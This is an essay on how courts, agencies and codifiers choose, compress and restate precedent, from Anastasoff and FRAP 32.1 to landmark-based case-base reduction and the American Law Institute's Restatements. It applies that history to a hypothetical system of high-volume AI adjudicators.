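In the year to September 2025, these courts issued final opinions or orders in 24,318 appeals, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-12*, which excludes the specialised Federal Circuit. They published 3,432 of these decisions and left the other 85.9% unpublished. The unpublished share ranged from 61.9% in the First Circuit, in New England, to 92.2% in the Ninth, which covers California and much of the West.

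Judges usually say they leave most decisions unpublished because of their workload, but that may not be the whole reason. The 2021 edition of U.S. Courts' *Table B-12* lists 28,485 decisions, 86.3% of them unpublished. The number of decisions fell by about 15% in four years, yet the share that judges published hardly changed. Figures from two years can't settle the question, but they fit the idea that judges think most appeals raise nothing new.

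### A tax refund and the judicial power

Faye Anastasoff wanted a tax refund of $6,436, and the government said she had claimed it too late. Eight years earlier, the Eighth Circuit had rejected "precisely the same legal argument" she was making in an unpublished opinion, *Christie v. United States*. She argued that *Christie* was not a precedent under the court's rules.

In 2000, a three-judge panel declared that part of the rules unconstitutional. *Anastasoff, Unpublished Opinions, and Federal Appellate Justice* (Tobias, 2002) sets out the reasoning of Judge Richard Arnold, who wrote the opinion. The Constitution gives federal courts only "judicial" power, and Arnold argued that the founders took this to include a duty to follow earlier decisions. If judges could choose which decisions counted, they could depart from the law without giving a reason. The full court could still overrule a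 bad precedent, but only by acknowledging it and explaining what was wrong with it.

Arnold knew that many judges thought there were too many appeals for every decision to set a binding precedent. He proposed creating more judgeships or, failing that, taking longer over each case and letting the backlog grow. He refused to accept "an underground body of law good for one place and time only".

The outcome was awkward for Arnold's position, because his principle had required the panel to follow *Christie*, an unpublished ruling that the tax authority abandoned the same year. While the panel was considering the case, the Second Circuit, in New York, decided the same tax question in the taxpayer's favour. The panel thought *Christie* barred it from asking whether that was the better answer, so Anastasoff lost. She asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government then paid her $11,437.32,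 including interest, and adopted the Second Circuit's interpretation. That left nothing to decide, so the full court vacated the panel's opinion. Arnold (2000) also wrote that decision, *Faye Anastasoff v. United States*, and said that the constitutional question remained open in the circuit.

The main judicial reply came in *Hart v. Massanari* (2001), where the Ninth Circuit considered whether to discipline a lawyer for citing an unpublished opinion. Judge Kozinski disputed Arnold's history. He wrote that eighteenth-century English judges treated earlier cases as evidence of the law, and that the private reporters who published those cases often left out or altered ones they thought wrong. Strictly binding precedent became possible only in the nineteenth century, with reliable reports and a clear hierarchy of courts. He also objected that Arnold's argument would require trial judges, who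 exercise the same judicial power, to follow one another's decisions, which they don't have to do.

Kozinski's practical objections bear more directly on AI adjudicators. He described an unpublished opinion as more or less a letter to parties who already know the facts. A precedent has to include every fact that matters, leave out the rest, and use wording that will work in future disputes. Courts had no time to write five times as many precedents. AI adjudicators presumably would have the time, and adding more of them costs far less than appointing judges, so Arnold's answer to the workload problem suits them better than it suited human courts.

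Kozinski also argued that publishing five times as many opinions would be unwise even if courts had the time, because most would repeat existing law in slightly different words and lawyers would later find conflicts that no judge had intended. The reason model shows how this can happen. In Case 1, a direct question outweighed public availability. If a second adjudicator decides an identical dispute for the seller but gives the importance of the fact as the reason, the outcome is the same, but the case base now also ranks importance above public availability. If a buyer later wins because the fact was public, against a seller who never asked, that ruling contradicts the second decision but not the first. Writing opinions faster would only produce more such conflicts.

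A flood of new precedent would also disadvantage the litigants with the fewest resources, as Levin argues in *Fairness and precedent*. Cheap legal search should reduce that disadvantage, though the party with better software would still find more. Leaving decisions unpublished may cause a different unfairness. *Is Unpublished Unequal?* (2021) examines the practice separately for people without lawyers and people in prison. If courts rarely publish decisions in these people's appeals, the binding law will develop mostly from disputes between parties who could afford counsel.

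The federal courts eventually settled on a compromise. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 32.1 lets parties in any federal appeals court cite unpublished opinions issued since the start of 2007. The rule does not set how much weight a court must give these opinions, and courts still treat them as non-binding.

Kozinski had warned that merely allowing citation of unpublished decisions would use up much of the time they saved, because judges would have to word each one with care. The available figures don't measure that, but they do show that courts now publish a smaller share of their decisions. He put the published share at about 20% nationally and 16% in the Ninth Circuit, and by 2025 these had fallen to 14% and 8%. In the Eighth Circuit, where *Anastasoff* began, more than half the decisions (995 of 1,885) were unpublished orders without comment. Orders without reasons give later parties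 little to cite, but these figures don't show whether the citation rule encouraged them.

### Choosing precedents in agencies and other countries

US government agencies also decide large numbers of disputes. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended in 2022 that each agency decide whether all, some or none of its appeal decisions should bind its adjudicators. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2023) gives high volume as a reason to limit how many decisions are binding, because adjudicators may be unable to find the ones that should control a case. It adds that first-level adjudicators rarely issue precedents.

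For agencies that select which decisions become precedents, the recommendation lists eight grounds for designating one. A decision may qualify because it answers a new question, clears up a point that has confused people, reconciles conflicting decisions or changes an existing precedent. The last ground covers any decision that may be a useful guide, which leaves the agency a lot of discretion. ACUS also recommends letting parties cite non-precedential decisions, and letting parties and the public ask for one to be designated later. The second suggestion seems particularly sensible, because an agency often can't tell on the day it decides a case whether the decision will matter.

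The Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from US immigration judges, is one of the agencies that designate only some of their decisions as precedents. It has typically designated a few dozen a year while deciding tens of thousands of appeals, or very roughly one in a thousand. A decision becomes a precedent if a majority of the Board's permanent members vote to designate it or the Attorney General orders the designation.

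In the United Kingdom, the Upper Tribunal designates some asylum appeals as "country guidance". These cases mostly settle facts, such as whether members of a particular group are in danger if they return to a country. Later judges must follow the guidance when the same issue arises on similar evidence, unless they have very strong grounds not to. AI adjudicators could do the same in the station disputes. A designated case might establish that sellers' agents can't realistically find approvals in minutes that nobody can search electronically, and adjudicators would accept this until someone produced evidence that the minutes had become searchable.

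China's Supreme People's Court has issued guiding cases since 2011. Lower courts recommend candidates, and one of its committees makes the final choice, favouring cases that are new, difficult, typical or of wide public concern. Courts are supposed to refer to these cases when they decide similar ones. Chinese courts handle tens of millions of cases a year, but there are only a few hundred guiding cases, so on most questions a judge will find none. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court opened a larger database of reference cases, starting with several thousand.

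Brazil's Supreme Federal Court can bind other courts with a sentence or two of text instead of a decided case. It can adopt one of these binding summaries only if it has already decided the constitutional question repeatedly and two-thirds of its judges agree. Courts must also currently disagree with each other or with the administration on the question, causing serious uncertainty and many cases on the same question. The court has adopted only about 60 summaries since 2007. Even these short texts need interpreting. A 2008 summary bars officials from appointing close relatives to public posts, and the court has since had to decide whether it covers political appointments such as ministers.

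### A hundred precedents a day

None of this would help much if AI adjudicators published as large a share of their decisions as the federal appeal courts do, which is about one in seven. At that rate, a million decisions a day would produce about 141,000 precedents, and it would take some 2,350 full-time readers to keep up. At one in a thousand, roughly the immigration board's rate, it would take 17. If the institution designated one in 10,000, two people could read all 100 new precedents each day.

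Designating so few would also greatly reduce contradictions between binding decisions. If one pair in ten million conflicts, as assumed earlier, a year's designated decisions would contain about 67 contradictions, compared with several billion if every decision were binding. The true number would probably be higher, since designated cases would tend to concern disputed points, but there would still be few enough contradictions for people to examine each one.

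But 100 precedents a day is 36,500 a year, more than ten times the number of opinions the federal appeal courts published in the year to September 2025. A newcomer reading 60 a day would need well over two working years to read the first year's precedents. Designation slows the growth of the law enough for people to follow new precedents, but they would still fall behind on the full body of precedent.

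### The other 999,900

Decisions that don't become precedents still determine who gets paid. If adjudicators disagree on a point that no precedent covers, two sellers with the same facts can get opposite results on the same day without creating a contradiction in the case base. A consistent set of 100 precedents could therefore make the system look far more coherent than its users find it.

People have a similar worry about US disability benefits. Perceived inconsistency among administrative law judges partly prompted ACUS's *Achieving Greater Consistency* (2013), which reports that these judges decided roughly 800,000 cases a year, mostly about disability benefits. The imagined system would decide more cases than that in a day.

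Arnold's objection is strongest here. If the seller is not allowed to mention that another seller won yesterday on the same facts, the institution never has to explain the difference. A rule like the federal one would let the seller cite the earlier decision without requiring the adjudicator to follow it. The institution could go further and let a party who finds two opposite rulings on the same facts ask for a precedent on the point. ACUS recommends considering a similar process, in which parties request a precedential ruling while their case is under way.

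Citation carries a risk with AI adjudicators, though. Recorded outcomes strongly influenced the models in Yao and colleagues' tests, so an adjudicator might follow an old decision even when it has been told that the decision isn't binding. It would be easy to keep non-precedential decisions out of the adjudicator's search results, but the parties could still quote the ones that suit them. Researchers could test fairly cheaply how well models follow a label such as "not binding".

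### Who picks the precedents?

A person or program that selects precedents from a million decisions a day could make almost any rule into law by choosing a decision that already applies it. Suppose 10,000 disputes a day concern buyers who kept quiet, and one adjudicator in 1,000 holds that a buyer may lie about public facts. The selector would have ten such decisions a day to choose from and would need only one. The facts of the selected case also matter, because a sympathetic seller may make a rule that favors sellers seem more reasonable than it is.

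The immigration system shows how much this power can matter even when there are few precedents. The US Attorney General can take over a case from the board and issue a precedent personally. Attorney General Sessions did this in 2018, ruling that people fleeing domestic violence would generally not qualify for asylum. Attorney General Garland vacated that ruling in 2021, and Attorney General Bondi reinstated it in 2025. Reading every precedent would not have prevented this churn.

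ACUS suggests asking adjudicators who did not decide a case for their views before designating it as precedent, but this would help less when the adjudicators are all copies of one model. Its suggestion to invite public comment seems more useful. The institution could also publish how many adjudicators had decided the same point the other way, to show when a precedent came from a tiny minority. Courts rarely have enough decisions on one point to do this, but a high-volume system would.

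Published selection rules would limit the selector's discretion too. Human institutions have tried versions of the four rules in the table, but using any of them to select precedents from AI adjudicators' decisions is only a proposal.

| Selection rule | Where institutions have tried it | Main weakness for AI adjudicators |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | US appeal courts and agencies, China | Too many disputes may count as new |
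| Disagreement | US agencies, Brazil | Misses mistakes that every adjudicator shares |
| Number of cases affected | Brazil | Leaves rare questions unsettled |
| Random audit | US disability benefits, to check quality | Mostly picks routine cases |

The most traditional rule is to make a decision a precedent only if it is novel. Software could apply this rule by checking whether existing precedents would allow a decision for either side. But a list of factors as long as CATO's allows millions of combinations, so in the early years a large share of disputes could pass that test. Most would be new only in a trivial combination of factors. The test would also miss any factor that nobody had thought to list.

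Selecting cases by disagreement focuses attention where people in the same position are getting different results. A human court has to wait for conflicting judgments to appear, but an institution using AI could run one case file through several companies' models and send it to the senior tier if their answers differ. This would still miss any bad answer that all the models give.

The number of pending cases a precedent would affect is the best guide to how much good it could do. If 100 precedents a day each settle a question that arises in 1,000 disputes, they cover 100,000 disputes. But choosing questions by this number alone would put those of large companies first, since they have the most disputes, and might never reach a question that arises a dozen times a year. Brazil requires both disagreement and many cases, which avoids using a precedent on a common question that everyone already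 answers the same way. This requirement still leaves out rare questions, so the institution might reserve a few of the 100 daily precedents for them.

Random audit is a poor way to choose precedents, but of the four methods, only it gives a representative picture of the decisions not designated as precedents. The US Social Security Administration already reviews a random sample of favourable disability decisions before they take effect. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendation* (2022) includes a separate recommendation on quality assurance in agency adjudication.

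Two more people could read 100 randomly chosen decisions a day. If one decision in 1,000 ignored a binding precedent, 1,000 disputes a day would go wrong, but the readers would see an example on only about one day in ten. Over a month they would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, if they knew the precedents well enough to recognise it.

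## Can a body of precedent be compressed without changing the law?

Even 100 new precedents a day would soon add up to more than a newcomer could read, so an institution might want to replace its case base with a smaller set of cases or rules that gives the same results. Engineers call compression lossless if someone can rebuild the original exactly from the smaller version, and lossy if not. A smaller set that preserves every outcome the old cases require may still lose the reasons for those outcomes, the number of adjudicators who agreed, or the evidence that an adjudicator made a mistake.

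### Keeping only the landmarks

Suppose three sellers of land win in turn. The first had asked directly about an important fact, which gives two factors in the seller's favour, {a, b}. The second had also asked, but the fact was public, {a, b, d}. The third was in the same position as the second and also had an agent, {a, b, d, e}. Factors d and e count against the seller. Under the result model, the third ruling forces the other two, because those sellers had the same factors in their favour and fewer against them. It also forces everything that they force, because any later seller whose case is at least as strong as the first or second has a case at least as strong as the third. The institution could therefore delete the first two rulings without changing what the model requires in any future dispute.

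The third ruling is a landmark, a case whose outcome no other case in the case base forces. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* that the landmarks alone force the same outcomes as the whole case base. Roughly, if a case is not a landmark, another case forces it. If that case is not a landmark either, yet another forces it, and so on until the chain ends at a landmark. Two identical cases would force each other and neither would count as a landmark, so the software has to remove duplicates first.

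This guarantee holds only for the result model. Suppose the second seller's ruling is Case 1 from earlier, which rested on the direct question (a) alone, while the third ruling rested on a and b together. Under the reason model, only Case 1 established that a direct question by itself outweighs public availability (d). If the institution deletes it, a seller with just {a, d} no longer has a guaranteed win. The reason model therefore needs a stricter test for safe deletion. Some remaining case must have gone the same way, against at least the same opposing factors, and for the same reason or part of it.

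Deleting precedents is also a problem if adjudicators count or weigh them. Suppose nine sellers and one buyer have won on exactly the factors {a, b, d}. Removing duplicates leaves one ruling on each side, so a nine-to-one majority becomes a tie. Methods like LOPA, which weight a precedent by how often other courts reached the same result, would also lose these counts. Keeping a tally of each side's wins beside each distinct set of factors would preserve them with little extra storage.

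### A woman with no earlier offences

Van Woerkom and colleagues tried the idea on 5,873 US records from data that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016 while investigating COMPAS, a program that scores people's risk of reoffending. Each record listed a person's age, sex, earlier offences, type of charge, days in jail and custody, and whether they reoffended within two years. The researchers treated each record as a decided case. They used a statistical model to determine which values of each feature counted towards reoffending, such as being younger or having more earlier offences.

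Only 88 of the records (1.5%) were landmarks, but just 473 (about 8%) were consistent with the rest. For each of the others, at least one landmark required the opposite of the actual outcome.

A few outliers caused most of the inconsistencies. The most influential landmark was a 49-year-old woman charged with a misdemeanour who had no earlier offences and had spent no time in jail, but did reoffend. Most of the other people were at least as risky as she was on every feature, so by a fortiori reasoning they should have reoffended too, but 2,296 of them had not. Conversely, a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences did not reoffend. The same reasoning required that result in 4,036 cases, but in 1,765 of those the person had reoffended.

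These records show whether people reoffended, which no adjudicator decided and which gave no one else a reason to do the same. To test the model on rulings, the researchers kept only age and earlier offences, which left 1,342 distinct records, and relabelled them by a sensible rule. The rule treats as high risk anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. Relabelling raised the share of consistent records from 4% to 100%, and six landmarks were then enough to represent 907 cases.

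Those six cases nearly reproduce the rule, but with a small gap. The rule treats a 70-year-old with four earlier offences as high risk, and none of the six settles that. The researchers found that if everyone over 100 counts as the same age, adding one invented case of a person that old with four earlier offences closes the gap and makes two of the six redundant. A senior tier of adjudicators could do something similar by deciding an invented dispute that replaces several real ones.

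Rulings by AI adjudicators would presumably be much more consistent than the recidivism records and less consistent than a single rule applied without error. But even a very low error rate could matter. Suppose 1,000 sellers have won on {a, b, d}, and 1,000 buyers have won on {d, e}, where the seller never asked and the fact was minor. Then one adjudicator misreads a file and rules for a seller on {d, e}. No seller could have a weaker case, so this ruling requires the seller to win all 16 possible disputes, and it makes the 1,000 sound rulings for sellers redundant. The compressed set would contain two cases with identical facts, one won by a buyer and one by a seller. A reader could not tell from the set that the buyer's win represents 1,000 rulings and the seller's win was a mistake.

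Landmarks are the weakest cases that each side has won, and wrongly decided cases are likely to be among them. Compression can therefore keep the errors and discard the ordinary cases that would reveal them.

The same property makes the landmarks a good list for people to check before deleting anything. One person could read 88 short decisions in a day and a half, and software could show how many other decisions each landmark contradicts. In *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, a separate study of the same data, van Woerkom et al. credit their approach with exposing a problem that seems to have gone unnoticed through years of scrutiny. A worse mistake can mask a lesser one, so the software would have to find the landmarks again after each correction. The people checking would also need authority to overrule, because a ruling that deliberately changed the law could contradict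 as many old decisions as a mistake does.

### How far real data shrinks

Van Woerkom and colleagues ran the same analysis on several other datasets, most of them at least partly artificial. The Dutch tort data, for example, lists all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no facts, with the outcome a formal version of the law gives for each.

| Data | Cases | Landmarks | Landmarks as share of cases | Consistent cases |
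|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company customers | 7,010 | 6,009 | 86% | 95.6% |
| University admissions | 500 | 90 | 18% | 91.2% |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 18 | 1.8% | 98.6% |
| Recidivism | 5,873 | 88 | 1.5% | 8.1% |
| Welfare benefit | 99,988 | 462 | 0.5% | 48.5% |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 23 | 0.3% | 100% |

How much a case base shrinks is a poor guide to its quality. The tort and recidivism data shrink by nearly the same proportion, yet almost all of the tort cases are consistent and almost none of the recidivism records are. The phone data is also highly consistent but hardly shrinks at all. If a year's 36,500 designated precedents shrank as much as the tort data, about 640 would remain, which is 11 days' reading, compared with more than 31,000 if they shrank only as much as the phone data.

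The results also depend on which side each fact is assumed to favour. When the researchers used a simpler statistical method to decide this for the phone data, the number of landmarks fell from 6,009 to 1,259 and consistency from 95.6% to 59.2%.

Correct decisions can do as much damage as mistakes if the model misdescribes the facts. The welfare data concerns an invented benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital, and every outcome follows the benefit's rules exactly. The hospital must be within a certain distance if the spouse is an in-patient and beyond it if the spouse is an out-patient. Distance therefore favours different sides in different cases, but in the model it can favour only one. In a reduced version of the data with four facts per case, a single correct refusal made every award inconsistent.

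The researchers then dropped the three facts that caused the problem and applied the remaining rules, and all 96,348 resulting cases were consistent. To fill the gaps, a program repeatedly found a combination of facts that no case settled, decided it under the rules, and added it to the case base, until it found no more. In the end, 19 landmarks settled every possible application. That is about as good as compression could get, but it relied on a complete set of rules from the start. AI adjudicators would work where the statute leaves something open, so someone with authority would have to decide each case that filled a gap.

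### Which cases can a program forget?

Computer scientists faced a similar problem in the 1990s with programs that solve new problems by adapting the solutions to old ones. As the store of old cases grows, searching it can take more time than the extra cases save. Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, looked for cases that a program could delete without reducing the range of problems it can solve, which they call its competence.

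For each stored case, their method estimates which of the other stored problems it could help solve (its coverage) and which cases could help solve it. It then sorts the cases into four groups and deletes them in this order:

1. Auxiliary cases, whose coverage lies entirely within that of another case that could solve them
2. Support cases, which form groups with the same coverage, so that one member can stand in for the rest
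3. Spanning cases, which link areas that other cases already cover
4. Pivotal cases, which no other case could solve

Smyth and Keane tested their method on a program that valued houses. The program started with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems, and it could learn new cases but never store more than 75. With their method, it could still solve all 160 problems at the end. When cases were deleted at random, it could solve 86% of them. It could solve 80% with an established method that kept the cases that saved the most computing time, based partly on how often the program used them. In a second test, Smyth and Keane calculated that the 20 pivotal cases and one case from each of seven support groups would have been enough, which is 27 of the original 50.

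This was one small program, but the poor result for frequently used cases is a warning against keeping only the precedents that an institution's adjudicators cite most. That would preserve many rulings on direct questions, but it might delete the only one on what happens when the town's minutes were forged.

The method has a more basic limitation for law. Competence only requires the program to produce an answer, but preserving the law requires the same answer as before. If a ruling for a seller and a ruling for a buyer could each serve as the model for the next dispute, the method might treat them as interchangeable and delete one. This would remove a contradiction but also settle a point of law as a side effect of saving space. Smyth and Keane note that pivotal cases are generally outliers, so their method, like compression by landmarks, would tend to keep the oddest rulings longest.

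It also relies on the stored cases resembling future ones, as Smyth and Keane acknowledge. Wilson and Leake (2001), in *Maintaining Case-Based Reasoners*, add that it assumes problems are spread evenly and that nobody can recover a deleted case from elsewhere. Disputes are unlikely to be spread evenly, but an institution could easily keep an archive of deleted cases.

Later researchers tried other ways to shrink a case base. *Remembering to Add* proposes building a small set by choosing which cases to add, instead of cutting down a large one. *Flexible Feature Deletion* deletes parts of cases, and reports that this may work better than deleting whole cases for the same saving in space, if the cases vary in size and their contents can be compressed. Legal decisions, with their pages of evidence and argument, seem to fit that description, but it is hard to know which parts a later adjudicator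 will need.

### Turning cases into rules

A language model could go further and replace thousands of decisions with a few sentences. Anyone can read a rule such as "a buyer must answer a direct question about an important fact", while the decisions behind it might run to millions of words. Whether such a text is accurate is a separate question from whether a court or legislature should officially adopt it.

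The main risk is that the summary leaves out facts that limited the original ruling. The seller in Case 1 had no agent of its own. Even if we read that ruling as resting on a and b together, it settles only {a, b} and {a, b, d}. The one-sentence rule does not mention agents, so it also settles {a, b, e} and {a, b, d, e}, which is the station dispute, even though no adjudicator had decided that a seller with its own agent should win.

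The effect grows quickly with the number of factors. Suppose 13 factors can favour the buyer, as in the CATO list, and only three were present when the seller won. A summary that mentions none of the 13 also covers every combination of the other ten, so it settles 2^10, or 1,024, times as many disputes as the ruling did.

Language models tend to drop such limits. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Even when asked for accuracy, most models stated the findings more broadly than the originals. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The rate for law could be higher or lower, because all the models the paper names are now out of date and scientific papers usually state their limits more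 explicitly than judgments do.

*Legal Rule Induction* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It gave models groups of similar precedents and asked for the rule behind them, including its conditions and legal consequence. Leading models over-generalised here too, and they also hallucinated. Training on the paper's examples improved the results markedly, so some of the weakness may come from too little training on the task.

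Careful human summaries also lose information. Putta and colleagues built their fact-checking test from expert summaries of US Supreme Court cases, and they acknowledge that using summaries leaves out the long and complex reasoning in the full opinions.

A summary can also be slanted. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), models summarise a German-language judgment as the lawyer for a client who resembles one of the parties, selecting the arguments and facts that would help that client. An institution could use this technique to check a rule it proposes to draw from a ruling, by having one model summarise the ruling for future sellers and another for future buyers. If the buyers' summary emphasised that the seller had no agent, but the proposed rule did not mention agents, the rule would need to be reviewed.

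Keeping the facts beside each rule would be a cheaper safeguard. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) used a language model to extract the facts that courts had established in criminal cases. General instructions did not work reliably, so the researchers gave the model examples and lists of phrases that typically begin or end such passages. Extraction cost $0.49 per 1,000 decisions, which comes to $490 a day for a million daily decisions, or about $20,000 for a backlog of forty million. The model occasionally invented text, particularly around special characters and unusual legal terms. Since it was supposed to copy passages word for word, ordinary software could catch most inventions by checking that each extracted sentence appears in the original, but this would not reveal relevant facts the model had left out.

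### Testing the smaller set

Before relying on a compressed set of precedents, an institution could have its adjudicators decide a sample of past disputes again, using that set instead of the full case base, and count how many outcomes change. It would also need to have them decide the same sample twice with the full case base, to see how many outcomes change even when the precedents stay the same.

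The sample has to be large. If none of 3,000 past disputes came out differently, the institution could be 95% confident that the true rate of change was below about 0.1%. At a million disputes a day, that would still allow up to 1,000 changed outcomes daily. Lowering the limit to ten a day would take about 300,000 disputes with no changes.

A rule that is too broad could pass this test. "A buyer must answer a direct question about an important fact" gives the right result in Case 1 and in every similar case that a seller won. It goes wrong only in disputes that the old precedents left open. The test on new disputes should therefore allow three answers: the seller must win, the buyer must win, or either may win. If either side could win a dispute under the old precedents but only one can under the compressed rule, the compression has made new law.

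When both the cases and the rules consist of factors, software can run this comparison for every possible dispute, even with a factor list as long as CATO's. Van Woerkom and colleagues used a theorem prover to check whether their case bases matched the rules behind them, without listing every combination. For rules written in ordinary language, testers would have to invent disputes close to the boundary, for instance by changing a decided case so that the seller has an agent.

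Formal equivalence also does not guarantee that an AI adjudicator will behave the same way. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, recorded outcomes swayed a model far more when the past cases were near-copies of the new request. Compression by landmarks removes most of the near-copies and leaves the extreme cases. An adjudicator that would have followed a nearly identical ruling might then be given only a distant one and give it less weight, even though the two are equally binding under the result model. An institution could measure this effect by giving a model the same disputes twice, first with the near-copies and then with only the landmarks.

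Finally, the institution needs to be able to recover the rulings it deletes. Suppose the ruling for the seller on {a, b, d, e} was kept and the two rulings it made redundant were deleted. A year later, the senior tier overrules the kept ruling, deciding that sellers with their own agents should look after themselves. The deleted ruling on {a, b, d}, where the seller had no agent, should now be a landmark again. If nobody can recover it, sellers without agents lose a protection that the senior tier never meant to remove.

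The institution doesn't need to take that risk to save storage. Forty million decisions of 2,000 words each come to roughly half a terabyte of plain text, which fits on one ordinary disk. Adjudicators could work from the compressed set, with each rule linked to the decisions it came from. To test recovery, the institution could overrule a randomly chosen landmark decision in a copy of the system, rebuild the compressed set from the archive, and check that the cases the landmark had replaced reappear.

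## Can periodic restatements keep the law coherent?

An institution could periodically issue a restatement, an organised text that sets out as rules what a body of decisions has established. Each edition could resolve contradictions, drop obsolete cases and be short enough for people to read. Lawyers have tried this on a large scale without computers. Adjudicators can ignore the old precedents only once someone with authority has adopted the text that replaces them. The Roman emperor Justinian gave his text the force of law and abolished what it replaced, whereas the American Law Institute has to persuade courts to follow its texts.

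### Justinian silences the old law

In December 530 Justinian told his minister Tribonian to turn the writings of the Roman jurists, whose opinions had carried legal weight for centuries, into a single usable work. According to *Pandectae*, an article in Smith's Dictionary, Tribonian and 16 colleagues drew on about 2,000 treatises containing more than three million lines. They kept 150,000, or about one in 20. Justinian had allowed ten years, but they finished in three. The result, the Digest, contains 9,123 extracts in 50 books.

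The compilers had orders to leave out anything obsolete or repetitive and to remove contradictions. Zimmermann (2012), in *Corpus Juris Civilis*, explains that they could also alter the jurists' words, since the material was at least 300 years old. Each extract still carried its original author's name, even where the compilers had rewritten it. Scholars began looking for these changes in the sixteenth century and eventually compiled a three-volume index of suspected ones. Most specialists now think earlier scholars suspected too many.

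The originals could have settled the question, but they soon disappeared. The only classical work that survives largely in its original form is a textbook by the jurist Gaius, which a scholar found in Verona in 1816 on parchment reused for another text. An institution that archives its old decisions would avoid this problem at almost no cost.

The compilers left some contradictions in. According to the generally accepted theory, three committees each read part of the literature, sorted extracts by topic, then compared the extracts on each topic and struck out the conflicts. This method easily misses a conflict between passages filed under different topics. In a famous example, one person hands over money as a gift and the other accepts it as a loan. The jurist Julian says in book 41, on acquiring ownership, that the recipient owns the money, but Ulpian says in book 12, on loans, that the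 recipient does not. Justinian had declared that anyone subtle enough could explain away every apparent contradiction, and lawyers have been trying to reconcile these two passages since the Middle Ages.

Justinian also ordered all older law "to fall silent" and banned commentaries on the Digest, fearing they would ruin its brevity. He allowed only Greek translations, cross-references and short tables of contents. It's unclear whether the ban covered law professors or only notes written into the law books, but the first commentaries appeared during his reign.

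An institution could more easily enforce such a ban against AI adjudicators, because it controls which texts they can search. But people write commentaries partly because rules need interpreting. If no ruling on what counts as a "direct question" were binding until the next edition, adjudicators could read the same rule differently in the meantime.

Justinian did more than any commentator to make the work out of date. His separate collection of imperial laws, the Codex, was complete in 529, but by 534 he had made so many reforms that it needed a second edition. He then kept issuing new laws, known as the Novels. He planned an official collection of them but never completed it, so lawyers relied on private ones. The largest that survives originally contained 168 laws, some of them by his successors.

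### How the American Law Institute restates the law

A group of prominent American judges, lawyers and professors founded the American Law Institute in February 1923. The institute's *About ALI* says the founding committee blamed the law's uncertainty partly on disagreement about fundamental principles, and its complexity on differences between the states. The committee also blamed the volume of case law. According to the blog Legal Evolution, the committee's report counted 17,000 volumes of American decisions and 7,000 of British ones, with another 180,000 pages appearing every year. At 500 words a page, the system imagined here, which makes a million decisions a day, would write 180,000 pages in about 65 minutes.

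The Institute's answer was the Restatement, a book of short rules on one subject, such as torts or contracts. Each rule comes with comments, invented examples and notes on the sources. In its handbook, the American Law Institute (2015) tells drafters to write rules in the present tense. A drafter would write that an offer "is terminated" when the person who made it dies, because "shall be terminated" would sound like a statute.

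Drafters have to consider four things for each rule:

- what most courts have decided
- which way recent decisions are moving
- which rule fits best with the rest of the law
- which rule works best in practice

The handbook calls weighing them "art and not science". If 30 states have adopted one rule, but the 20 that considered the question most recently adopted another, the drafters may side with the 20. They must then say openly that they are departing from the majority and explain why.

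The American Law Institute's *Project Life Cycle* describes how a draft becomes official. One or more Reporters, usually law professors, write it. Expert advisers and interested members comment, the Reporters revise it, and the Institute's Council reviews it. The full membership then debates the draft at an annual meeting and votes. Anything the members reject goes back to the Reporters, and the cycle repeats until both the Council and the members have approved every part. They don't vote on the notes about sources, which the Institute says are not necessarily its official opinion.

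Restating the law takes years. A timeline by the American Law Institute (ALI) shows that it had still not published a Restatement by 1931. In *Restating Copyright*, Sprigman, Gervais and colleagues, the Reporters for the copyright Restatement, write that their 83 sections took more than a decade. Updates are slow too. In the summer 2026 issue of the *ALI Reporter*, one of the drafters now revising the rules on torts says that many provisions of the second Restatement were identical to those in the first, from 1934. He describes the old rules on citizen's arrest and defence of property as "a bit long in the tooth".

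A Restatement has no legal force until a court or legislature adopts it. Elihu Root, the former Secretary of State who presented the plan in 1923, hoped a Restatement would provide a "prima facie statement" of the law, which courts would apply unless a lawyer could show it was wrong. Courts have often treated Restatements roughly this way. In 1965 the second Restatement of Torts included a rule making sellers liable for dangerously defective products even if they had been careful. Few courts had gone that far, but most states adopted the rule within about 15 years. *ALI Copyright Restatement Project*, a page by the Copyright Alliance, a critic of the Institute, concedes that judges cite Restatements and that they play a significant role in court decisions.

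But courts and legislatures can also refuse to follow a Restatement. Texas applies a stricter version of the economic loss rule than the Restatement does. In 2018 Ohio's legislature declared that the Restatement on liability insurance did not represent the state's public policy. The spring 2026 issue of the American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* carries a complaint about "unfair attacks" that opponents of the liability insurance Restatement had organised in several state legislatures.

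### Describing the law or choosing it?

Critics object that a Restatement takes sides where courts disagree, and so makes law while claiming to describe it. Gold and Gordon (2023), in *The American Law Institute*, explain that this is hard to avoid because no field of law is free of controversy and each Restatement aims to give a single version of every rule. That version might be the majority's rule or the one the Reporters think best.

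The best-known recent example is a draft on consumer contracts. The Federalist Society's *Principles and Restatements* argued in 2019 that the draft created a standard no court had used. The three Reporters who wrote the draft answered that they had simply summarised trends in American law, the Jenkins Law Library reports. The members debated it for hours without reaching a final vote. At a later meeting, they added a section telling courts to interpret standard terms against the business that wrote them. According to the American Tort Reform Association, a lobbying group that opposed the project, the Reporters objected that this section did not reflect prevailing case law.

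The copyright project drew a similar complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Senators Attack Objectivity of ALI's New Copyright Restatement* (2026) says more than a third of the participants reportedly resigned and asked the Institute to remove their names. The two senators' *Letter to ALI on Copyright Restatement Project* (2026) cites a 2019 objection by members of Congress that courts should rely on the statute's text and not on a Restatement's "novel interpretation" of it.

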